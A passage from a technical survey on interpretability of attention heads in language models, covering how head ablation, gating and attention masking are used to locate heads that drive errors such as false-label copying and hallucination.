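Heads may respond to the same input without affecting one another, as in the shared-driver structure. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) contains an example. On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with an evidence passage, average attention entropy in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.941. The paper attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. The method worked less well on datasets without such a passage. The first layer's entropy probably reflects how well the passage fits the answer, which later heads could also detect independently.

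Something similar may explain part of van Dijk's result. Attention over the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.77. Hard or ambiguous questions might produce both unusual attention and wrong answers. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) calls a probe a "redundant signal" if it only repeats information already visible in the prompt or the output.

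An attention pattern can also be a result of the model's answer rather than its cause. For the yes/no questions, Wang and colleagues inserted both "Yes" and "No" into the model's output and recorded attention from the inserted token. The answer was already there when the heads computed the pattern, so the pattern can't have caused it. Recording attention just before the answer avoids this problem, but a late head might still attend to "Lyon" because earlier layers have already made it the leading candidate. The same doubt applies to heads that attend to an answer letter suggested by the user.

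Conversely, information can be present before the model makes much use of it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma-2 to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. At layer 18, probes could distinguish the three styles perfectly, yet removing the directions that separated them had little effect on the next-token prediction. Doing the same at layer 22 or 26, depending on the style, had about 80 times as large an effect.

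Some heads will also correlate with errors by chance. If a model has 32 layers of 32 heads and none of these 1,024 heads has anything to do with its errors, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would still pick out about ten of them. The problem is worse when searching for pipelines, because the model contains 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, and even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would give around 500 false pairs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

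Researchers usually test heads on prompts not used to choose them, as Huang requires. In GPT-2, ranking all 144 heads by the effect of removing them gave almost the same order on the old and new prompts (rank correlation 0.974). New prompts guard well against chance results, but not against shared inputs or after-effects, which will recur on every prompt.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

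Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence, with a single attention layer added. Attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of how much each word mattered, and Jain and Wallace could often change the weights drastically without changing the prediction. For one negative film review, shifting the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01.

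Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention from the input, so it might never produce the weights that researchers substitute by hand. And a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. When they trained models to keep the same predictions while attending differently, the resulting attention was less extreme on film reviews. It was also less useful as a guide for a simpler classifier, which scored 0.70 with the altered weights and 0.905 with the originals. But on three of their six datasets, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention may have contributed little to the predictions there.

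*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how the field then moved from inspecting attention to removing heads, while still using attention maps to generate hypotheses. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly in four generative models, increasing every head's attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% at a distance of five tokens. This did not reliably help two of the models, had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in a third, and apparently did some harm in the fourth.

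They conclude that average attention mostly describes a computation rather than driving it. That seems right for averages, but the experiment changed all heads at once, so it is weak evidence about whether one head's attention matters. They also didn't check that attention had shifted at longer distances, where several of the null results occurred.

### Testing groups of co-active heads by removing them

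Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, asked whether heads that are active together form a circuit. The study used two ordinary (dense) models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The inputs were 2,000 natural texts and 2,000 artificial sequences with repeated patterns.

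For each text, Xu took the largest attention weight of every head at the position of interest. A head got a value of $+1$ if this weight was above the head's own median and $-1$ if it wasn't, so each head was "focused" on half the texts. Xu then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the value of head $i$, $h_i$ is its individual bias, and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between heads $i$ and $j$. The fit uses one logistic regression per head to predict that head's value from the values of all the others. A positive coupling means that two heads tend to focus on the same texts even after accounting for the other heads. This helps exclude links that arise only through a third head, but it doesn't remove the influence of the text itself, which isn't a variable in the model.

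A clustering algorithm grouped strongly coupled heads. Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched existing labels of what the heads attend to, such as the previous token, then picked one cluster for its size, isolation and consistency of labels. The procedure therefore relied partly on information about the heads' functions.

In the final step, the closure test, Xu set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing five random sets of the same size. If the group is a circuit, removing it should raise the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) and lower both accuracy and the correct token's logit.

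| Model and text | Heads removed | Layers | Change in loss | Average change for random sets | Change in right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | seven, from 0 to 9 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
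| OLMoE, natural (one routing group) | 22 | eight, from 0 to 15 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |

All four groups in the dense models passed, some more convincingly than others. On artificial text, the effects on loss and logit were only about 2 to 3 standard deviations beyond those of the random sets. OLMo's accuracy on that task also started at just 1%, so it had little room to fall.

On natural text, some effects exceeded 50 standard deviations, but five random sets are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and a group no different from those sets would still have the largest effect one time in six. The comparison also seems less strict than the one on artificial text, where Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the group. The natural-text comparison seems to follow the general protocol, which draws them from all remaining heads. The chosen groups were in the first few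 layers, which every later layer depends on, so some of the extra damage might come from their position.

On natural text, the right token's logit in Pythia fell by 3.00, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers partly made up for the missing heads. But by the definition of the loss, the logits of competing tokens must have fallen by almost as much overall, and a uniform fall in all logits doesn't change the probabilities. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence of damage, and a logit margin would have been more informative than a single logit.

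The mixture-of-experts model gave a different result. Across all natural texts, OLMoE's clusters bore no relation to the labels. Xu then sorted the texts by how the router had handled them, and in one group of 637 texts the clusters matched the labels about as well as in some of the dense tests. The match was 3.05 standard deviations above the average for ten random divisions of the texts, so the grouping was statistically real. (This figure measures agreement with the labels, not the effect of removing heads.)

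Yet removing the 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65, so they clearly failed the test, which requires the loss to rise. On texts outside the routing group the loss fell by 1.25, even though a circuit specific to that group should matter more inside it. Xu concludes that the heads mostly contributed noise. The result is slightly less clear-cut, because inside the group the correct token's logit fell, which counts as damage under Xu's own criteria, and accuracy barely changed.

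The most tightly coupled group was OLMo's five heads on artificial text, which are all in layer 0. Every pair had a positive coupling, and removing the five did as much damage as removing all 16 heads in that layer. But because they share a layer, they can't form a pipeline among themselves, and their co-activation must come from the input. The study tests whether co-activation is evidence of shared function in general, not specifically in errors, and finds that in these models it sometimes is.

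### Detecting errors and proposing candidates

Detecting errors doesn't require knowing their causes. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, van Dijk's probe reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with a published 0.70 for semantic entropy, which requires generating several answers per question. The detector from Wang and colleagues averaged 0.93 across six models and four benchmarks. Results for simpler measures are more mixed. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention entropy has limited power in most heads. Because associations can reverse between datasets, a detector needs testing on the kind of question people will use it for.

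Correlations also help researchers decide which heads to test. In one experiment, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* measured how many directions each head's output varied in. Partway through training, this measure singled out four of the 16 first-layer heads. Removing those four reduced accuracy on the task from 98% to 40%, while removing four others had no effect. Without the measurement, the researcher would have had to search 1,820 possible sets of four.

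Such a list can include heads that don't matter and leave out heads that do. Xu also tested versions of the models saved during training. After about a billion tokens, Pythia's previous-token heads attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a random position, but removing them did no damage. In OLMo, after two billion tokens, the heads that would later specialise in the first token of a text did not yet attend to it more than to other tokens, but removing them already reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads did. A search based on attention to the first token would have missed these heads.

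## What removing or masking a head measures

Testing whether a candidate head affects the answer requires changing the head's output. Researchers usually do this by ablation, in which they rerun the same prompt with that output replaced and compare the logit margins. The result depends on the replacement, because later layers take the whole residual stream as input, including whatever replaced the head's output.

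### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Let $h(x)$ be a head's output on prompt $x$, and let $M(x, a)$ be the model's output when $a$ replaces $h(x)$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several replacements, including four that contain no information about the current prompt:

$$\text{zero: } a = 0 \qquad \text{mean: } a = \mathbb{E}[h(X')] \qquad \text{resample: } a = h(X')$$

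$$\text{optimal: } a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent random prompts from the same task, and $L$ measures how far the altered output is from the original one. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over the task, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one random prompt. For optimal ablation, researchers use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that changes the model's outputs least.

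The difference between zero and mean ablation is easiest to see by splitting a head's output into two parts, as Park, Jeong and Kang do in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025):

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the average output and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose that $\mu$ adds 0.5 to the margin of "Lyon" over "Paris", and that $\delta(x)$ adds another 0.4 when the user suggests "Lyon". If no other component responds, zero ablation lowers the margin by 0.9 and mean ablation lowers it by 0.4. Only the second figure measures the head's response to this prompt in particular.

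The choice of prompts for the average matters. If they all contain a wrong suggestion, $\mu$ includes the head's general response to wrong suggestions, and mean ablation leaves that response in place. Differences in prompt length can also distort the average. Li and Janson average separately at each token position, but only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there would just be the output on that prompt. They pool the later positions to avoid this.

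Resample ablation gives later layers the head's output from a different prompt. Li and Janson therefore distinguish deletion, which removes information about the current prompt, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

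Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their reasoning, most of the damage from the usual methods is spoofing.

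The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson's benchmark was counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a closely matched prompt (here, one with different names). Optimal ablation gave nearly the same ranking as the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation replaces a head's output with the constant that best preserves the model's original outputs, including its wrong answers. This makes it a conservative test of a head's role in an error. If the error still shrinks, it probably depended on information the head supplied about that prompt.

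The table also includes two methods that don't replace a head's output with a fixed or random value.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the head's output to 0 | What happens if the head contributes nothing, not even its usual average? |
| Mean ablation | Inserts the average output | Does the answer depend on how the head responds to this prompt? |
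| Resample ablation | Inserts the output from a random prompt | What happens if the head supplies information about something else? |
| Optimal ablation | Inserts the least damaging constant | How well can the model manage without information from this head? |
| Soft gates | Learns how much of each head to keep | Which combination of heads best supports the chosen answers? |
| Attention masking | Stops chosen tokens from attending to others | Does the answer depend on that direct transfer of information in these layers? |

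### When zero and mean ablation disagree

An intact head almost never outputs exactly zero. Its attention weights add up to 1, so it always outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and when no token is relevant it may attend to the start of the text. During training, later layers receive the head's average output on nearly every text and can learn to depend on it as a fixed offset. Zero ablation removes that offset, and the normalisation before each later layer then rescales everything else.

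*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found that zeroing any one first-layer head in a small four-layer model late in training raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats (units of natural-log probability). The paper cautions that some of this increase may come from the unfamiliar input that zeroing creates. Switching off random components during training would make zero a familiar value, but Li and Janson point out that it would also encourage the model to spread each job over more components.

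A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice can matter. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal vectors with a small number of active features, on the output of layer 12. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find the head that activated it, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences.

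| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 is the source of the feature, but mean ablation of head 3 doesn't weaken the feature at all. The largest change under mean ablation is an increase after removing head 2. Perhaps the feature depends on head 3's constant contribution but not on its response to the particular sequence, although self-repair by other heads could also hide a real dependence.

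The two methods sometimes agreed, even in this layer. Removing head 6, which mattered most for accuracy on the sequences, weakened a different feature by about 30% with either method. The experiment covers one layer of one model and measures features instead of answers, so it can't show how often such reversals happen.

Mean ablation isn't always better. Park and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with mathematics competition problems. Removing five heads linked to reasoning reduced the score from about 60 to about 50, but so did removing five heads from the circuits of the model's predecessor. They suspect that when prompts differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, the average output at a given position may not represent anything in particular.

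They switched to zero ablation and treat its results only as evidence of what happens when heads are completely absent. That caution seems right, because zeroing a handful of heads linked to trivia questions reduced the same model's scores to 0 on all four mathematics and science tests. This looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of one skill. In a larger version of the model, the equivalent removal raised two of the four scores and slightly lowered the others.

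### Huang's audit of GPT-2 small

Ablation doesn't correctly measure a head's effect if the code replaces the wrong numbers, even when the replacement value is a good one. Huang found this bug in existing ablation code for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

In each layer, every head produces 64 numbers per token position. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the output projection $W_O$, which gives the 768 numbers that the layer's heads add to the residual stream:

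$$[z_1, z_2, \dots, z_{12}]\, W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^{h}$$

where $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ before the projection and $W_O^h$ is the part of the matrix that acts on it. To remove the third head, one sets $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code instead zeroed the third group of 64 numbers after it. By then each number can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so the code removed a mixture of their outputs and left most of the third head's contribution in place.

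Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model received four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to produce the fourth. Huang measured the effect of removing a head as the drop in the log-probability of the right word. Across all 144 heads, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. A researcher could not have told from the faulty ranking itself that it was wrong.

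Huang used log-probability because accuracy can miss the effect of removing a head when a model gets nearly all or none of the answers right. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing any answers. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, it got 0.0% right, so its accuracy could not fall further. The average log-probabilities were −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, and both could still rise or fall.

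When prompts are chosen because the model gets them wrong, accuracy starts at 0%, so even random disruption can only leave it unchanged or improve it. Removing a head can also erase most of the wrong answer's lead without changing accuracy, if the right answer still doesn't win. The logit margin between the two answers captures that partial effect, but it still needs controls for general damage to the model.

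For the main test, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and measured them on 100 others. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. Their average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, and no set in either group had as large an average effect as the chosen heads. All these figures average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they don't measure the effect of removing five heads at once.

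The chosen heads clearly matter for copying, at least under zero ablation, the only kind Huang ran. They aren't all induction heads, because three of them are in the first layer and an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

The evidence that these heads matter *especially* for copying is much less clear. Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying and got a difference of 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets. About 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). DistilGPT2 did show a clear difference of 0.492 ($p = 0.001$), so the lack of a clear difference may be particular to GPT-2. Arithmetic is also a slightly odd comparison because neither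 model can do it, and a task that the model performs well would be more informative.

### Learned gates on heads

Removing heads one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, just before the output projection, and choose the gates that minimise

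$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The model's weights stay frozen. The first term favours gates that make the target text $y$ more probable. The second uses a clipped inverse sigmoid, $\sigma^{-1}$, to push gates gently towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Without this push, an open gate would be ambiguous, because a useless head might also stay open with nothing to close it. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each sign of $\lambda$, from the same starting point, then sort the heads into three classes.

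| Class | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Predicted effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | open | open | Target text becomes less probable |
| Interfering | closed | closed | Target text becomes more probable |
| Irrelevant | open | closed | Little change |

They tried this on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. To validate the classes, they switched individual heads fully on and off in order of their scores. The probability of the target text changed as predicted for all three classes. This is a fairly weak test, because the fitting had optimised the same probability and the other heads kept their fitted gates instead of running normally.

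A more independent check compared the scores with results from activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Heads that patching had linked to recognising a task, or to following abstract patterns such as ABA, had clearly higher facilitation scores than other heads. But the comparison used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, because the scores varied so much from fit to fit.

On the syntax questions, 68–73% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but fewer than 2% did in all ten. Interfering heads were even less stable. Depending on the model and task, 14–59% of heads interfered in at least one fit, but at most 1.3% did in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active. An "interfering" label from a single fit is therefore weak evidence that a head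 causes errors.

The labels also depend on the target text. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, use the model's own answers as the target. They divide multiple-choice answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5, and fit gates to each group. A head that facilitates the confident wrong answers helps produce those errors, but the method makes it a candidate for removal even if it also facilitates confident right answers. Ren and colleagues also use "interfering" for the pattern that Nam and colleagues call "irrelevant", so readers can't compare those labels directly.

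A variant by Nam and colleagues comes closer to testing specificity, because it fits one set of gates to disable one ability while preserving another. They fitted gates on five word tasks to disable instruction-following but keep learning from examples, then tested them on a sixth task, forming plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. Gates fitted to do the reverse were less selective, reducing accuracy to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions. In principle, researchers could use the same approach to contrast wrong answers with right ones.

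### Masking attention between tokens

Ablation and gating change everything that a head writes. Attention masking leaves the head running but stops chosen tokens from attending to chosen others. If $s_{ij}$ is the score before softmax for token $i$ attending to token $j$, and $R$ is the set of blocked tokens, then masking sets $s_{ij} = -\infty$ for every $j$ in $R$. The new attention weights are

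$$a'_{ij} = 0 \;\text{ for } j \in R, \qquad a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in R} a_{ik}} \;\text{ for } j \notin R$$

*WISH* (2026) derives the second formula, which redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens in proportion to their original weights. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to "Lyon" and 0.1 to each of three other tokens. Blocking "Lyon" raises each of the others to 0.33, so the head loses one source and copies more than three times as much from the rest.

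Masking tests whether an answer depends on a direct transfer of information between certain tokens in certain layers. Researchers often mask every head in a layer together, which doesn't show which heads transfer the information. Masking can also fail to show that an answer depends on the information if an earlier layer has already copied it to a token that remains visible.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) used masking to trace an error in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options and doesn't generate text. Each option consists of a name, such as "billing", and a description. A marker token before each option collects the information used to score it. The researchers moved every name onto another option's description and counted the option with the right description as correct. On 320 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right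 name, and therefore the wrong description, 66.9% of the time.

They then blocked each marker from attending to its own option's name. Doing this in layers 14 to 17 of the 28 reduced the errors to 16.2%. Accuracy with the names in their original places barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers from the question, the text or the other options instead changed the error rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window. Masking attention in these layers is evidently not disruptive in itself.

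No single layer matched the effect of masking all four layers in the window, which reduced the error rate by 50.7 points. Layer 16 came closest, with a reduction of 41.2 points. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model reads the name redundantly across several layers. But masking layer 16 alone achieved about four-fifths of the reduction, so the reading isn't spread evenly. They had predicted that the model would read names in the first third of the network, but masking there had almost no effect.

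Activation patching also supports this location. Copying the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the moved names restored almost none of the right answer's lead at layer 12, but 70–90% of it at layer 16.

Individual heads had much smaller effects. Mean ablation of a single head never reduced the error rate by more than 8.8 points. Khan and colleagues chose the ten strongest heads using two kinds of question and tested them on two others. Removing these heads reduced errors from 75.0% to 66.9%, compared with 73.6% for ten random heads. Zero ablation gave a similar result, 65.0%. Removing 80 heads reduced errors to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9%. Masking probably worked better because it affected all 64 heads in the window but blocked only one of the things they read.

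A head's attention weights on the names were a poor guide to the effect of removing it, with a correlation of 0.01. For windows of layers the correlation was 0.73, but there were only 13 windows and they overlapped.

Reading the names often helps the model answer correctly, so this route is not specific to errors. With all the descriptions deleted, the model still answered 83.8% of questions correctly from the names, and masking layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 61.5%. Names and descriptions also compete, since blocking the markers from attending to the descriptions in the same layers raised the error rate from 66.9% to 86.2%.

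Another version of Laya, trained on examples with altered names, followed the name only 11.2% of the time. Blocking the descriptions raised that rate to 55.9%. The training apparently strengthened the competing route and left the original one in place.

The study supports the claim that information moves from names to markers in the middle layers, which is one step of a proposed pipeline. It doesn't show which heads move the information, or whether those heads depend on earlier ones.

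### Minimum checks for an ablation claim

Five checks are the minimum for claiming that a head has an individual effect on an error. None of them tests mediation.

1. The code has to change the right numbers. Huang's automatic tests confirm that the chosen head's slice becomes zero before the output projection, that every other number there stays the same, and that switching off the intervention restores the original output exactly.

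2. The measure has to be graded, such as the logit margin, and researchers should also report the two logits separately.

3. The effect has to hold on prompts that played no part in choosing the heads. Switching to different kinds of question, as Khan and colleagues did, is a harder test than using more prompts of the same kind.

4. The random control heads should come from the same layers as the chosen heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this by removing an equal number of randomly chosen heads from each layer. It becomes difficult with large groups. When the study selected 512 heads, about 27% of the total, they filled more than half of some layers, so the control group had to include some of the same heads.

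5. The effect should survive a second replacement value. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and mean ablation reduced it by 36.3%. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. The study otherwise relies on zero ablation, so this agreement shows that the selected heads matter under both methods, but mean ablation might still have selected different ones.

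## Heads whose removal makes errors rarer

Since 2023, researchers have found groups of heads whose removal makes a particular kind of mistake rarer, usually by comparison with removing random heads. Most of these findings are good evidence that the heads contribute to the mistake, but much weaker evidence that one head acts through another, because almost none of the experiments measured that.

### False labels in worked examples

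In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with wrong labels, followed by a new item to classify. In their toy task, a prompt might contain "tomato: sport" and "hockey: animal" and end with "beet:". The wrong labels were consistent, so if one vegetable was labelled "sport", every vegetable was.

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 falsely labelled examples than with correctly labelled ones. The false labels also influenced which wrong answers it chose. On tasks with three or more labels, it was twice as likely to choose the label that the false examples implied as it was before seeing any examples.

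Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the model false examples start to lower accuracy. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. It then diverged sharply at what they call the critical layers, which were layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. Accuracy with false examples declined after that, so on all but one dataset, reading the answer after layer 16 gave better results than running the whole model. They call this pattern "overthinking" and found it in all 11 models they tested.

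One experiment tested which components cause overthinking by zeroing either all the attention heads or all the MLPs after layer 16. Removing the late heads raised GPT-J's average accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.6%, while removing the late MLPs raised it only to 38.0%. But in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, removing the late heads lowered accuracy slightly, from 45.2% to 44.4%, so late attention may not explain overthinking in every model.

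Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that find similar earlier examples and copy their labels. If $x$ is the new item, $c$ its class, $y_i$ the label shown for example $i$, $c_i$ the true class of that example and $L$ the number of labels, the prefix-matching score of head $h$ is

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a^h(x, y_i)$$

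where $a^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the new item to that label. With three labels, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the labels of other vegetables and 0.2 to the remaining labels scores $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$. A head that attends equally to the labels of all three classes scores 0. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

Zeroing the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores on the toy task, about 1% of all its heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between using correctly and incorrectly labelled examples across 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct examples fell by about 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it. This is a fairly demanding test, because the choice of heads didn't depend on the test datasets.

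Removing five heads also narrowed the average gap about as much as removing all the late heads, which cut it by about 40% (from 28.1 points to 16.9). The match is only approximate because the two figures average over datasets in different ways. But if removing all the late heads helps, removing random late heads might help more than removing random heads from anywhere in the model. This suggests that random late heads would be a stricter control than the random heads used, which came from the whole model.

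Results were less consistent when only some labels were wrong. With half the labels wrong, removing the five heads widened the gap by 5.2% on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, while removing random heads narrowed it by 7.3%. On SICK, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, removing the five heads widened the gap by 19.7%, and removing random heads widened it by 11.0%. Averaged over all datasets, removing the five heads still narrowed the gap by 15.1%, while removing random heads widened it by 16.5%. Nearly all of that 16.5% comes from one dataset, where removing random heads more than tripled the gap. Such percentages are unstable when the original gap is small.

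Halawi and colleagues also used the logit lens to check whether each head's output favoured the false label over the correct one. On the toy task, the five heads favoured the false label by 6.5 logits on average. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

By itself, such a score is a poor guide to what removing a head would do. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in mathematics and describes a head in a Phi model that contributed 2.89 logits directly to the wrong sign's lead on determinant problems, more than any MLP layer. Ablating the head changed the lead by only 0.46, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. In a Gemma model, some late heads made no direct contribution but still affected the lead through later MLPs. Halawi and colleagues largely avoid this problem because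 they also removed the heads they identified, but they removed them only as a group, so the effect of each head is unknown.

Removing the heads left more than half of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components or that setting the heads' outputs to zero did some damage itself. They recommend trying average outputs instead of zeros.

The study identifies heads that plausibly receive information from earlier heads, but it doesn't identify those earlier heads. To treat the label after "tomato" differently from the label after "hockey", a head needs information about what came before each label. Only attention can carry that information from one position to another, so an earlier head almost certainly supplies it. Halawi and colleagues similarly suggest that the receiving heads appear in late layers because earlier layers may not yet have encoded whether an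 example is correct. They didn't look for the components that supply this information, but other researchers later proposed a wider circuit for false demonstrations.

### Heads that drive hallucination and heads that resist it

Vision-language models often accept a false premise about an image. Asked about an object that isn't there, they may answer as if it were. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible for this in five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

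They ran each model on the same image with a misleading question and with a neutral one. They then reran the misleading question, replacing one head's output with its output from the neutral run. The head's score is the resulting fall in the margin of the false answer over the true one, averaged over 256 examples:

$$I_h = m(\text{misleading}) - m(\text{misleading, with } h \text{ from the neutral run})$$

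A head with a positive score pushed the model towards the false answer, and Jiang and colleagues call such heads hallucination-driving. They use hallucination-resisting for heads with a negative score, which pushed the model away from it.

In all five models, the driving heads had more total influence than the resisting heads, 1.51 times as much on average. Resistance was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads accounting for 27.2% of all resistance and the top five driving heads for 14.0% of all drive.

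Jiang and colleagues call their method path patching, but they let everything after the head respond to the change, which makes it activation patching in this report's terms. Their score therefore measures a total effect, and it can't distinguish a head that writes the false answer itself from one that passes the premise to a later head.

In the ablation experiment, the models generated answers normally on 500 new examples. Zeroing the driving heads reduced hallucination in every model, and zeroing the resisting heads increased it. Zeroing equal numbers of both gave rates in between, often close to the original rate or above it. Zeroing an equal number of random heads made little difference, but these came from all layers, while the driving and resisting heads were mostly in the middle and later layers.

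The driving heads also affected answers to questions unlike those used to find them. The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted the false premise on two benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues chose the heads using training questions from the first benchmark.

| Model | False object, intact | False object, driving heads removed | Second benchmark, intact | Second benchmark, driving heads removed |
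|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 22.5 | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 25.9 | 44.6 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 22.4 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 42.9 | 94.0 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 66.1 | 99.2 | 95.0 |

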